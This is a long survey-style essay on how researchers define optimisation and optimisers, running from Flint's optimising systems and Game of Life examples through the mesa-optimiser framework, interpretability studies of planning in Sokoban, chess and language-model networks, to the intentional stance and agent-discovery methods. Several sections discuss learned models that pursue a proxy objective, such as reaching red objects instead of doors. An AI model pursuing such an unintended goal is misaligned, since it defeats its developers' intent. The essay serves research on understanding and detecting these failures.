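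Some programs find the best answer without trial and correction. To minimise (*x* − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2(*x* − 3), set this to zero and solve for *x* = 3. It never has a rough estimate that someone could disturb. A commenter on Flint's essay thought this was plainly optimisation and that his definition left it out.

Flint asked why the definition shouldn't depend on change over time. The commenter answered that an optimisation problem, such as finding the lowest point on a curve, can be stated without mentioning time, so it would be surprising if the solution had to involve time. Another participant thought that one-step methods rely entirely on an internal model of the problem, whereas other methods test and adjust.

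The objection is a good one. Imagine a robot that uses a one-step calculation to decide where a vase should go. If it recalculates whenever the vase moves, the robot and the vase form an optimising system. If it does the same calculation only once, moves the vase and switches itself off, nothing corrects later disturbances. Flint's definition describes self-correction, which is only one way to get a result reliably. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had allowed for others by counting the snake's strike as purposeful even without feedback.

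The first commenter also saw a practical risk with programs that solve many small problems by repeated adjustment and then combine the answers in a single calculation. One could identify target sets only for the small problems, and making each of those safe might not make the whole program safe.

### How small the target has to be

Flint's definition doesn't specify how much smaller the target must be than the basin. In the discussion, he suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by comparing their sizes. A rock that stays where someone puts it would score zero, because its basin and its target are the same size.

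This has the same problem as Yudkowsky's score had with the list of zeros, because a program that keeps setting a variable to zero looks more powerful if the variable has more bits. One can make any system look powerful by adding irrelevant variables to its description and supposing that each always returns to zero. The commenter who pointed this out thought that choosing the simplest description might help, but that people with different ideas of simplicity would still get different scores.

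Flint doesn't have to imagine the world without the optimiser, but he still has to decide which states to count and how much weight to give each one. Those decisions were most of what made the baseline hard to choose.

Whether something is an optimising system also depends on the choice of target. A satellite isn't one if the target is its present orbit, because it won't return to that orbit after a push. If the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite low enough for the atmosphere to slow it down is an optimising system.

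### The definition in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) tried to define robustness and retargetability precisely in a very simple world. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Everything on the board follows these rules, so nothing distinguishes an agent from its environment.

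They therefore define an operation that places a pattern *p* into a context *c*, a board containing whatever else is there. The pattern is robust for a target set *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every context in *C*, the board eventually reaches a state in *P*. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true. A disturbance is part of the context, such as a moving object that will hit the pattern fifty steps later, so the definition doesn't cover interventions by someone outside the game.

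Their main example is the eater, a small pattern that destroys gliders, which are groups of five live cells that travel diagonally across the board. If the board contains only an eater and gliders approaching it from the right direction, it ends up containing only the eater. Krakovna and Kumar compare this to a ball settling at the bottom of a valley. A glider by itself doesn't qualify, because it won't return to its old course if something deflects it.

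At first they also counted the empty board as an optimising system, since a few stray live cells soon die and leave it empty again. They withdrew this example when they realised that every finite pattern "recovers" in the same way from stray cells in the empty space around it, so the definition includes everything unless there is some measure of the target set's size. They considered using the number of states in the set, the number of live cells, the area those cells cover and the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but didn't settle on any of these.

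"Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life" calls a pattern retargetable if, for each of several possible targets, a small change makes it robust for that target. A glider gun sends out a stream of gliders, and rotating the gun sends them to a different quarter of the board. One can also build a working computer in the Game of Life and give it a new target by changing its input.

This example suggests a conflict between the two properties. If a small change can give a system a new target, an accidental one can too. The computer isn't robust in any context that alters its input. Krakovna and Kumar left open how general the conflict is and which property should worry people more in an AI.

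### Decay and reversible laws

Optimisation is easier in the Game of Life than in physics because, as Altair (2022) pointed out in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, objects in the game often just disappear, and two different boards can turn into the same board. The eater depends on this to destroy a glider without leaving any trace of it on the board.

The laws of physics appear to be reversible, which means that two different states never turn into the same state. A thousand starting states therefore lead to a thousand different later states, which can't all fit into a target set of ten. If a reversible world has only finitely many states, it must eventually return to the state it started in. Altair concluded that no long-term optimisation is possible in such a world.

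Balls still come to rest at the bottom of valleys. As a ball slows, it warms the ground and the air, and the exact pattern of heat depends on where the ball started. Different starting states therefore lead to different final states, but these look the same to anyone who ignores the heat. Yudkowsky's example of the switch and the photon works for the same reason.

This is a problem for Flint, who wanted to ground the definition in physics and described the states of his computer as arrangements of its atoms. If states are counted that way, the target set of a closed system can't be smaller than the set of starting states that end up in it. The definition only works if someone chooses coarser facts to count, such as the position of the ball or the number in the computer's memory.

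One commenter made a similar objection about a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. Entropy increases as the mushroom grows, so more arrangements of atoms correspond to the box with a full-grown mushroom than to the box with only soil and spores.

Flint had already considered the more familiar point that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays. The power runs out, the house and its builders fall apart, and only a uniform gas is left. He suggested that one could either supply power from outside or require the system to tend towards its target only up to some time *T*. The time limit is a sensible answer to eventual decay, since nobody expects a thermostat to last forever. But it doesn't help with the mushroom, because entropy increases while the mushroom is still growing. An outside power supply helps more if the system can also get rid of waste heat, but then the system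 is no longer closed.

Flint didn't count the universe's drift towards disorder as optimisation, or counted it as an extremely weak kind at most. Nearly all possible states of the universe are disordered, so the target states would make up almost the whole basin of attraction.

### Dovetail's work on the definition

Altair and Alfred Harwood now lead Dovetail, a research group that studies the nature of agents mathematically. Dovetail (2025) announced a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, to pay for more researchers. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* acknowledges that the field has no accepted definition. Dovetail accepts that a simple attractor is an optimiser, though a boring one, and thinks optimisation may happen during only part of a system's history.

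*Order-theoretic optimization*, another page on the wiki, replaces the target set with an ordering of states, and defines a system as optimising if its state moves up some such ordering as time passes. This definition covers a case that a commenter had put to Flint, of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. No speed would satisfy this person, so there is no target set, but there is a clear direction of improvement.

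Flint had been reluctant to use orderings because one can always invent an ordering that a given system moves up. Altair admitted in the discussion of his *Draft introduction to optimization* that his framework has this problem, since one can define the ordering as whatever path the system followed. Flint's definition partly avoids it. If someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are rolling, they will come to rest in different positions, so they have no common target state. Altair's framework lacks this safeguard because he chose to study single paths, a difference from Flint that he mentioned in the discussion of mattmacdermott's post.

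An ordering also can't show whether one system optimises more strongly than another. To compare strength, Dovetail adds probabilities and measures the change in bits, which again requires choosing a baseline. Dovetail's *Optimization* page uses "optimisation power" for the amount of optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. It uses "optimiser" only when one can trace the optimisation to a particular region of the system.

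Dovetail's larger aim is to understand agents, but Flint's definition doesn't separate them from other optimising systems. The reviewer of Flint's essay thought this was its main shortcoming. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to learn. If people ignore learning and worry about optimisation in general, they will have to group pandemics and runaway global warming with dangerous AI, although these need very different solutions. Flint had given a tree as an example of an optimising system that is not an agent, but the reviewer wanted an example that was an AI.

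In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggested that an optimising process which succeeds in a wide range of worlds probably has to work out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly. If someone proved this, a broad enough basin of attraction would be evidence about what is inside the system. The obvious counterexample is a lookup table, which lists a response to every possible situation and needs no understanding of them. But such tables soon become enormous. One covering every sequence of thirty yes-or-no observations would need more than a billion entries, while a program that calculates the right response might be short.

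Progress has been slow. In early 2025, Altair wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the group had produced two posts with small original results and no papers. By early 2026 it had more results. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* describes a project that represents policies as finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and shows that all the policies meeting certain standards of robustness share a similar feature. An earlier theorem showed that general agents contain models of the world, and Santiago Cifuentes, another fellow, extended it to agents that act partly at random and can observe only part of their surroundings. But a system could contain such a model without using it to compare possible plans.

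## The view that optimising requires an internal search

Yudkowsky and Flint both defined optimisation by what a system brings about. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued against this approach in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Filan worried that programmers might build optimisers without noticing. For example, someone might train a neural network to control a robot and keep the version that earns the most reward. That network might itself choose actions by searching for ones that score well on some measure, and the measure might match the reward only in situations that came up during training. Filan wanted to be able to detect this by reading the program before anyone ran it.

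### Bottle caps and livers

Filan criticised definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap screwed onto a bottle of water meets such a definition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimising. Filan credited the example to the researcher Abram Demski.

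Filan didn't find the cap example entirely convincing, because Yudkowsky could reply that the cap is more simply described as a rigid object than as an optimiser. So he added the example of his liver, which has no simple description. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine it doing anything else that would make him much richer. The test therefore implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance, when it actually removes toxins and makes proteins.

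The test can also miss an optimiser, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to thought experiments in which someone acts for their own reasons but would have done the same thing anyway. For example, one robot might tidy a room while a second stands by, ready to take over if the first is missing. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, so the test doesn't count that robot as an optimiser, even though it does all the tidying.

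Several commenters proposed ways to keep a test based on behaviour. One imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, which nobody could get off the bottle. An ordinary cap keeps the water in under a much narrower range of conditions, so perhaps the breadth of that range matters. Another suggested that an optimiser must sense something, have at least two options, and link what it senses to the option it takes in a way that tends to raise some objective. By this test, the liver would not be optimising its owner's bank account, because it senses the blood but not the account.

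These replies handle the examples fairly well, and the first is close to Flint's later definition. But measuring how many conditions a system can cope with requires either already understanding how it works or running it in many of them, which Filan wanted to avoid. In a later review, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced a definition that could be checked from a system's mechanism alone.

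### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A satnav that compares routes by their estimated travel times is an optimiser in this sense, but a road sign that points down the fastest route is not, even if both always indicate the same route.

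The algorithm that trains a neural network, usually some form of gradient descent, searches possible settings of the network's parameters for ones that score well. Most trained networks just apply what training has built into them. An image classifier makes few errors because training reduced them, but it generally doesn't search when it labels a photograph. If a trained network also runs a search of its own, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

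Each optimiser has its own objective. The programmers choose the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective; training finds one that works. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent trying to reach a door would then earn the same reward as one trying to reach something red. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

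This is why the paper defines optimisers by their structure. Both versions of the agent behave identically in training, so an observer can't tell which objective each one uses. Finding the objective that best fits a system's behaviour doesn't identify optimisers either, because every object has such an objective. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The paper also compares training to evolution and mesa-optimisers to human brains, but presents this only as an analogy that is unlikely to survive "intense scrutiny".

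### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues expected searches to appear when a system faces many different situations. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a search would add nothing. To show how this changes, they used Yudkowsky's bits in a simple model. Training has *P* bits of optimisation power to spend, and there are *N* situations that each call for completely different behaviour. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits. Training spreads the remaining bits over the *N* situations, whereas the network can direct its whole search at whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

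(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 20 of that. If there are 10 situations, a network with no search gets 100 bits in each, while a network whose training went entirely into search gets 50. If there are 100 situations, the first network gets 10 bits in each and the second still gets 50.

They also argued that training tends to favour simple programs, and that a search can be a short way to write down complicated behaviour. Describing the route through one large maze takes a long list of turns, but a program that can solve any maze may be quite short.

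*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that short programs can be very slow. Human programmers like short code because it is easy to write, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and every option it evaluates and rejects uses up some of it. A large collection of rules of thumb might do better with the same amount of computation. The post allows for exceptions such as randomly generated mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn. Hubinger and colleagues had also expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimisers. Their model gives a reason to expect search in varied environments, but it leaves out the computation that searching uses each time the network runs.

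### Selection, control and two kinds of optimiser

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) thought that the new definition covered only one of two things people call optimisation. In selection, a process can try a candidate, find out how good it is and then try another, and only the final choice counts. Simulated annealing, in which a computer improves a design by testing many variations of it, is an example. In control, there is only one run. A heat-seeking missile can't try a route and start again, and each turn it makes affects which turns are available next.

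The optimisation power of a selection process is easier to measure because all the candidates are available for comparison. Measuring the missile's optimisation power requires imagining flights that never happened, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

The 2019 definition includes selection but excludes control that involves no search. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. Such a missile would have no goal in the paper's sense. A plant has no goal in this sense either, although it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. Demski agreed that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but thought that systems can start to resemble agents without searching.

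Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program can't take back a move, so playing a game is control, but it selects each move by examining thousands of possible continuations. One commenter suggested that anything with an internal search is automatically an optimising system in Flint's sense. Another doubted this because a search compares options only within the program's model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the option that looks best may turn out badly. The first replied that the search still moves the program's own memory towards a target state. That is true, but it doesn't show that the world outside the computer moves towards one.

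Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguished programs that solve a stated problem from systems that steer their surroundings. Suppose a haulage company uses a program to find its cheapest delivery schedule. The program searches through schedules and prints the best one, but does nothing to make the deliveries happen. A simple learning agent, on the other hand, might keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, and always take the action with the highest entry for the situation it is in. It would come to push its environment in a consistent direction without running a search.

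By the 2019 definition, the scheduling program is an optimiser and the simple agent isn't, even though only the agent steers anything. Skalse had seen no good argument that a problem-solver would start to steer the world just because it became more powerful. Someone replied that a problem-solver wouldn't usually make this change itself, but that further training could. That could happen, but it would depend on how people continue to train the program, not on how well it solves problems.

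### What counts as a search, and as an objective

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a model which stores a separate output for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer". If someone recorded a chess program's move for every possible position in a table, the table would play exactly the same chess, but on their view only the program would count as an optimiser.

This is consistent, since the search happened while the table was being filled in. But a complete table would be exactly as dangerous as the program it copied, so the definition is useful only because such tables are usually too big to build. A search can still find a move in positions that a table of realistic size leaves out.

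It is also unclear what counts as a search. The post on gradient descent defines it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth objected in the comments that this describes only the crudest methods. He defined search as any general procedure that can take a problem from a broad class and return a good solution, and said that better procedures examine fewer candidates. The post's author replied that this would include the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, which calculates the answer directly without considering any wrong ones. Flint's readers had run into the same difficulty with programs that find a minimum in one step. If a search has to compare candidates, a system could stop being an optimiser by getting better at its task, which would be an odd result for anyone worried about powerful AI.

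Requiring an explicit objective raises similar problems. A thermostat stores its target temperature as a setting, so the target is easy to find. But Demski pointed out that a more complicated device might have many sensors that each trigger different corrections, without storing the target in any one place. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer", which would make it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

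### Whether harm needs a search

*Malign generalization without internal search* (2020) describes a spacecraft that learns to land on a pad that is always red in training. The craft learns three rules: fire the right thruster slightly harder if red ground is to the left, fire the left one harder if it is to the right, and fire both equally if it is directly below. Later the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so the craft flies competently to the crater. It makes the same mistake as the agent in the maze, but without comparing any plans.

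Evan Hubinger replied that simple systems can go wrong in this way, but that a system probably needs optimisation to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. He was quite uncertain about this. The post had anticipated the reply with a hypothetical set of fixed rules that could call on powerful subroutines, including ones that search for a proof or for the fastest route to Paris. The searches might work properly while the rules applied them to the wrong situations. Hubinger regarded such a system as a search whose objective changes with the situation, and thought the rules would be easy enough to find and understand.

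The lander example shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without a search, but not that it could do so on a dangerous scale. The post's version with subroutines is more capable only because it contains searches. Even so, an inspector who looked only for one stored objective might miss a fault in the rules. Hubinger and his co-authors had written in 2019 that they were worried about a system pushing towards a coherent but unsafe goal, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

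### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found fairly good evidence of a mesa-optimiser in a small network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

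Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They guessed that if the network planned, it would track, for each square, the side from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

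To check, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict such facts from a network's internal activity. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the answers itself. The answers, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

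They then altered the plans. They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. A probe had learned a pattern of activity for each answer, and the researchers added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long route. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar strength. Similar changes made the network push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. In the published examples, the arrows moved to the long route as well, so the network seems to have acted differently because it had a different plan.

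Bush and colleagues counted a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their definition doesn't require an explicit objective. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a network of the same design makes its choices, and found that it stores its plan in grids of numbers. Each grid stands for one direction of movement, and a high number at a square means that a box there will go that way.

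Some of the network's weights extend a route by one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can take its place. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers stopped 59 of the grids that store routes from carrying information from one step to the next, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 grids that don't store routes reduced it by only 10.5%.

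Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimisers which act as agents exist. The network clearly compares alternatives, but its objective is harder to find. Each step in the game slightly reduces the reward, so the network ought to prefer short routes, and it usually does. But the numbers in its plan don't measure length. The network tends to choose short routes because it finishes building them first. The researchers showed this by giving it two unfinished plans, each two squares from completion, and it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

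So the network represents where the boxes should go, but its apparent preference for short routes is a side effect of how it searches. This unusually well-understood example meets the 2019 definition if a partly represented objective is enough, but not if the system must internally represent everything it reliably favours.

### When the rest of the network overrules the search

Finding a search inside a system doesn't always reveal what the system will do. Jenner and colleagues (2024) showed that the neural network of the chess engine Leela represents future moves when solving a puzzle, even without the engine's separate search program. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer gave the winning move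 but the full network chose a different one.

The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The network had learned a bias towards safe moves that is sensible in most games, but here it overrode the result of the look-ahead.

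Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a mesa-optimiser's own objective determines what its behaviour appears to aim at. That claim fits awkwardly with Leela, where look-ahead is one influence among several. The result doesn't refute their definition, and looking a few moves along one promising line is a weaker achievement than comparing many lines. But the result weakens the main reason for wanting a structural definition, which was to predict what a system will do in untested situations.

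### Planned words in language models

The evidence is weaker for language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that reading a future word from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model planned it. For example, a probe could predict the later output of a program that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that the model uses.

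Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also shape the words before it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internal activity they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" when it should. Switching off the features that represented "accountant" made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger often corrected it.

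The same models did little planning over longer distances. When they completed rhyming couplets, they often had a rhyme ready in advance but rarely built the line around it. Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did build lines around a planned rhyme. It settled on "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and wrote a line that led up to that word.

Working back from a chosen word shows that a model can represent a goal and prepare for it, but not that the model considered several words and scored them, as the 2019 definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise a goal.

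## The view that optimising is a matter of what description predicts best

Someone playing chess against Deep Blue can be fairly sure of losing just from knowing that it plays to win, even if they cannot predict any of its moves and do not know how its program chooses them. Some writers think that calling something an optimiser means only that an observer can describe its behaviour most briefly by ascribing a goal to it.

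### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. Dennett thought we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything if doing so helps us predict it.

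*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting". The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays well even without the program's search through future moves. Describing this network mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. On the 2019 definition, one would have to find a search inside the network before calling it an optimiser, but for Dennett the way it plays is enough.

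### The length of the message

In 2008, Yudkowsky made this more precise using the idea of minimum message length. Someone sending a full record of what a system did could first state the system's goal and how good the system is at achieving it, then use that statement to shorten the rest. If the whole message doesn't get shorter, he wrote in *Optimization*, viewing the system as an optimisation process has no predictive benefit. *Measuring Optimization Power* also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation.

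Suppose a chess engine plays 100 games, and an observer who knows nothing about its aims considers a win, a draw and a loss equally likely. Reporting each result takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, so reporting all of them takes about 158 bits. If the engine wins every game, a statement that it aims to win and is strong enough to succeed can replace the list of results. If that statement takes 40 bits, the gain is 118 bits. If the engine instead wins 90 games and draws 10, reporting the results takes about 47 bits in addition to the statement, and the gain falls to a little over 70 bits. Unlike the score for optimisation power, this calculation includes the bits needed to specify the target.

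Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times. "It wants heads" saves most of the 100 bits needed to list the tosses, so the coin meets the first condition. But "it always lands heads" saves just as much and is shorter, because it omits the claim that the coin can get what it wants. The coin therefore fails the second condition.

The chess engine seems to fail in the same way, since "it always wins" would also replace the list of results. Its goal is only worth mentioning if it also predicts something else, such as the moves. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) remarked that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves in chess, but even that saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per move. If the engine makes 40 moves a game, describing it by its goal saves about 13,000 bits over the 100 games that "it always wins" would not.

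The engine's own program would do better still, because running it would predict every move exactly. With 35 legal moves in each position, this saves another 1.8 bits a move, or 72 bits a game. If the program were a million bits long, the savings would exceed its length after about 14,000 games. The mechanical description would then be the shorter one, and the engine would fail the second condition even though it hadn't changed.

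Yudkowsky accepted something like this. He called the second condition an epistemic one, and thought that a powerful enough mind might not need to take the intentional stance towards a human, because it could model the brain like the moving parts of a machine. For less powerful observers, a goal is the better description when they can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps that lead to it. By contrast, the only way to predict where billiard balls will stop is normally to work through the collisions.

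### Whether anything could count

In the comments on *Optimization*, Robin Hanson objected that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, one could explain any behaviour as optimising some preference. (A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence.) For example, one could say that a man who trips over a kerb wanted to trip over it at that moment. Hanson added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

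Part of the explanation is that an arbitrary goal takes a lot of information to state. If a coin produces a random-looking string of 30 heads and tails, one could hypothesise that a mind wanted exactly that string. But specifying the string takes 30 bits, which is the most the hypothesis could save. Yudkowsky compared evidence to money. An observer spends some of it on the hypothesis that an optimiser exists, some on inferring its target and some on inferring its power, and the goal has to explain enough of the remaining evidence to make an "epistemic profit".

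He told Hanson that beliefs about a system's preferences must yield predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He thought that expecting preferences to be stable was enough of a prior to reason about aliens or evolution, and that things of the same kind, such as humans, often have similar preferences. This answers the case of the man at the kerb, because if he enjoys tripping, we should expect him to trip again.

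Another commenter asked whether an AI could discover what people value by looking for a simple utility function behind their behaviour. The commenter had once thought so, but now thought the AI would need some human guidance to start with, partly because it is hard to tell what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that supports this commenter. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The pair fits the person's behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

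Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function. By an earlier theorem, whatever an AI does on that person's behalf, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

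The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means choosing the pair that the shortest program can produce. But three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

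One can calculate π from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair is π with a few lines of code added, so it can't be much more complicated than π either.

Simplicity also can't be used to tell a goal from its opposite. We can describe a strong chess player as wanting to win and choosing good moves for winning, or as wanting to lose and choosing the worst moves for losing. Both descriptions predict the same moves, and the second is only a few symbols longer.

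The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, but someone could contrive a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any account people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to specify the size of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

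The result weakens Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson. A wish to lose, combined with perverse planning, is as stable as a wish to win and leads to the same predictions in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Without them, an AI meant to give people what they want could do great harm. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to predict the next move, because both descriptions predict the same one.

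### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An agent tries to maximise a utility function, though it may make mistakes. Let *M*(agent) and *M*(device) be the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, each averaged over many possible agents or devices. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

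P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

They tested this on an object moving around a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. The devices they considered choose each move from what is directly in front of them and the direction of their last move. The agents head for a balloon by the shortest route, with some errors. Taking −log₂ of each probability gives the number of bits needed to describe the path:

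| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |
| Turns from one balloon towards another, if agents may change goals | 93 | 44 |
| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 93 | 133 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and the path was longer. The formula gives a 92% probability that a device produced the random path. But a plain list of 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and neither the agent description nor the device description is shorter than that. The formula has to favour one of the two descriptions even when neither meets Yudkowsky's first condition.

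The last two rows support Hanson's point about priors. The object follows the same path in both, but whether it looks like an agent depends on whether the observer had allowed for its goal to change.

In the most general version, a device can be any computer program, and describing something by its goals loses most of its advantage. A single program can work out what an agent with any given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the length of that program in extra bits. This is also why describing a person as wanting nothing did so well in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because the shortest program for π might itself calculate the best way to reach a goal. Orseau and colleagues considered penalising devices that take a long time to run. But they didn't penalise agents for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggested an extra penalty on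 complicated goals, the size of which the observer would also have to choose.

### Reacting to changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, found two faults in tests based on compression. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that attributing a goal to it can't make the description shorter. The tests also consider only what a system actually does, so they might count a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe as an agent.

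"Discovering Agents" proposed instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. By choosing right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will choose left. If they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the mouse slip more often than not, it will also choose left, because it will then probably end up on the right.

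The experimenters can also test whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on the right. They make its chance of getting cheese the same on both sides and see whether it still adjusts to the ice. If it stops adjusting, its position was only a means to the cheese. Experiments can therefore separate ends from means, which the commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had found hard. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond in the best way to the experimenters' changes, which rules out the perverse planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

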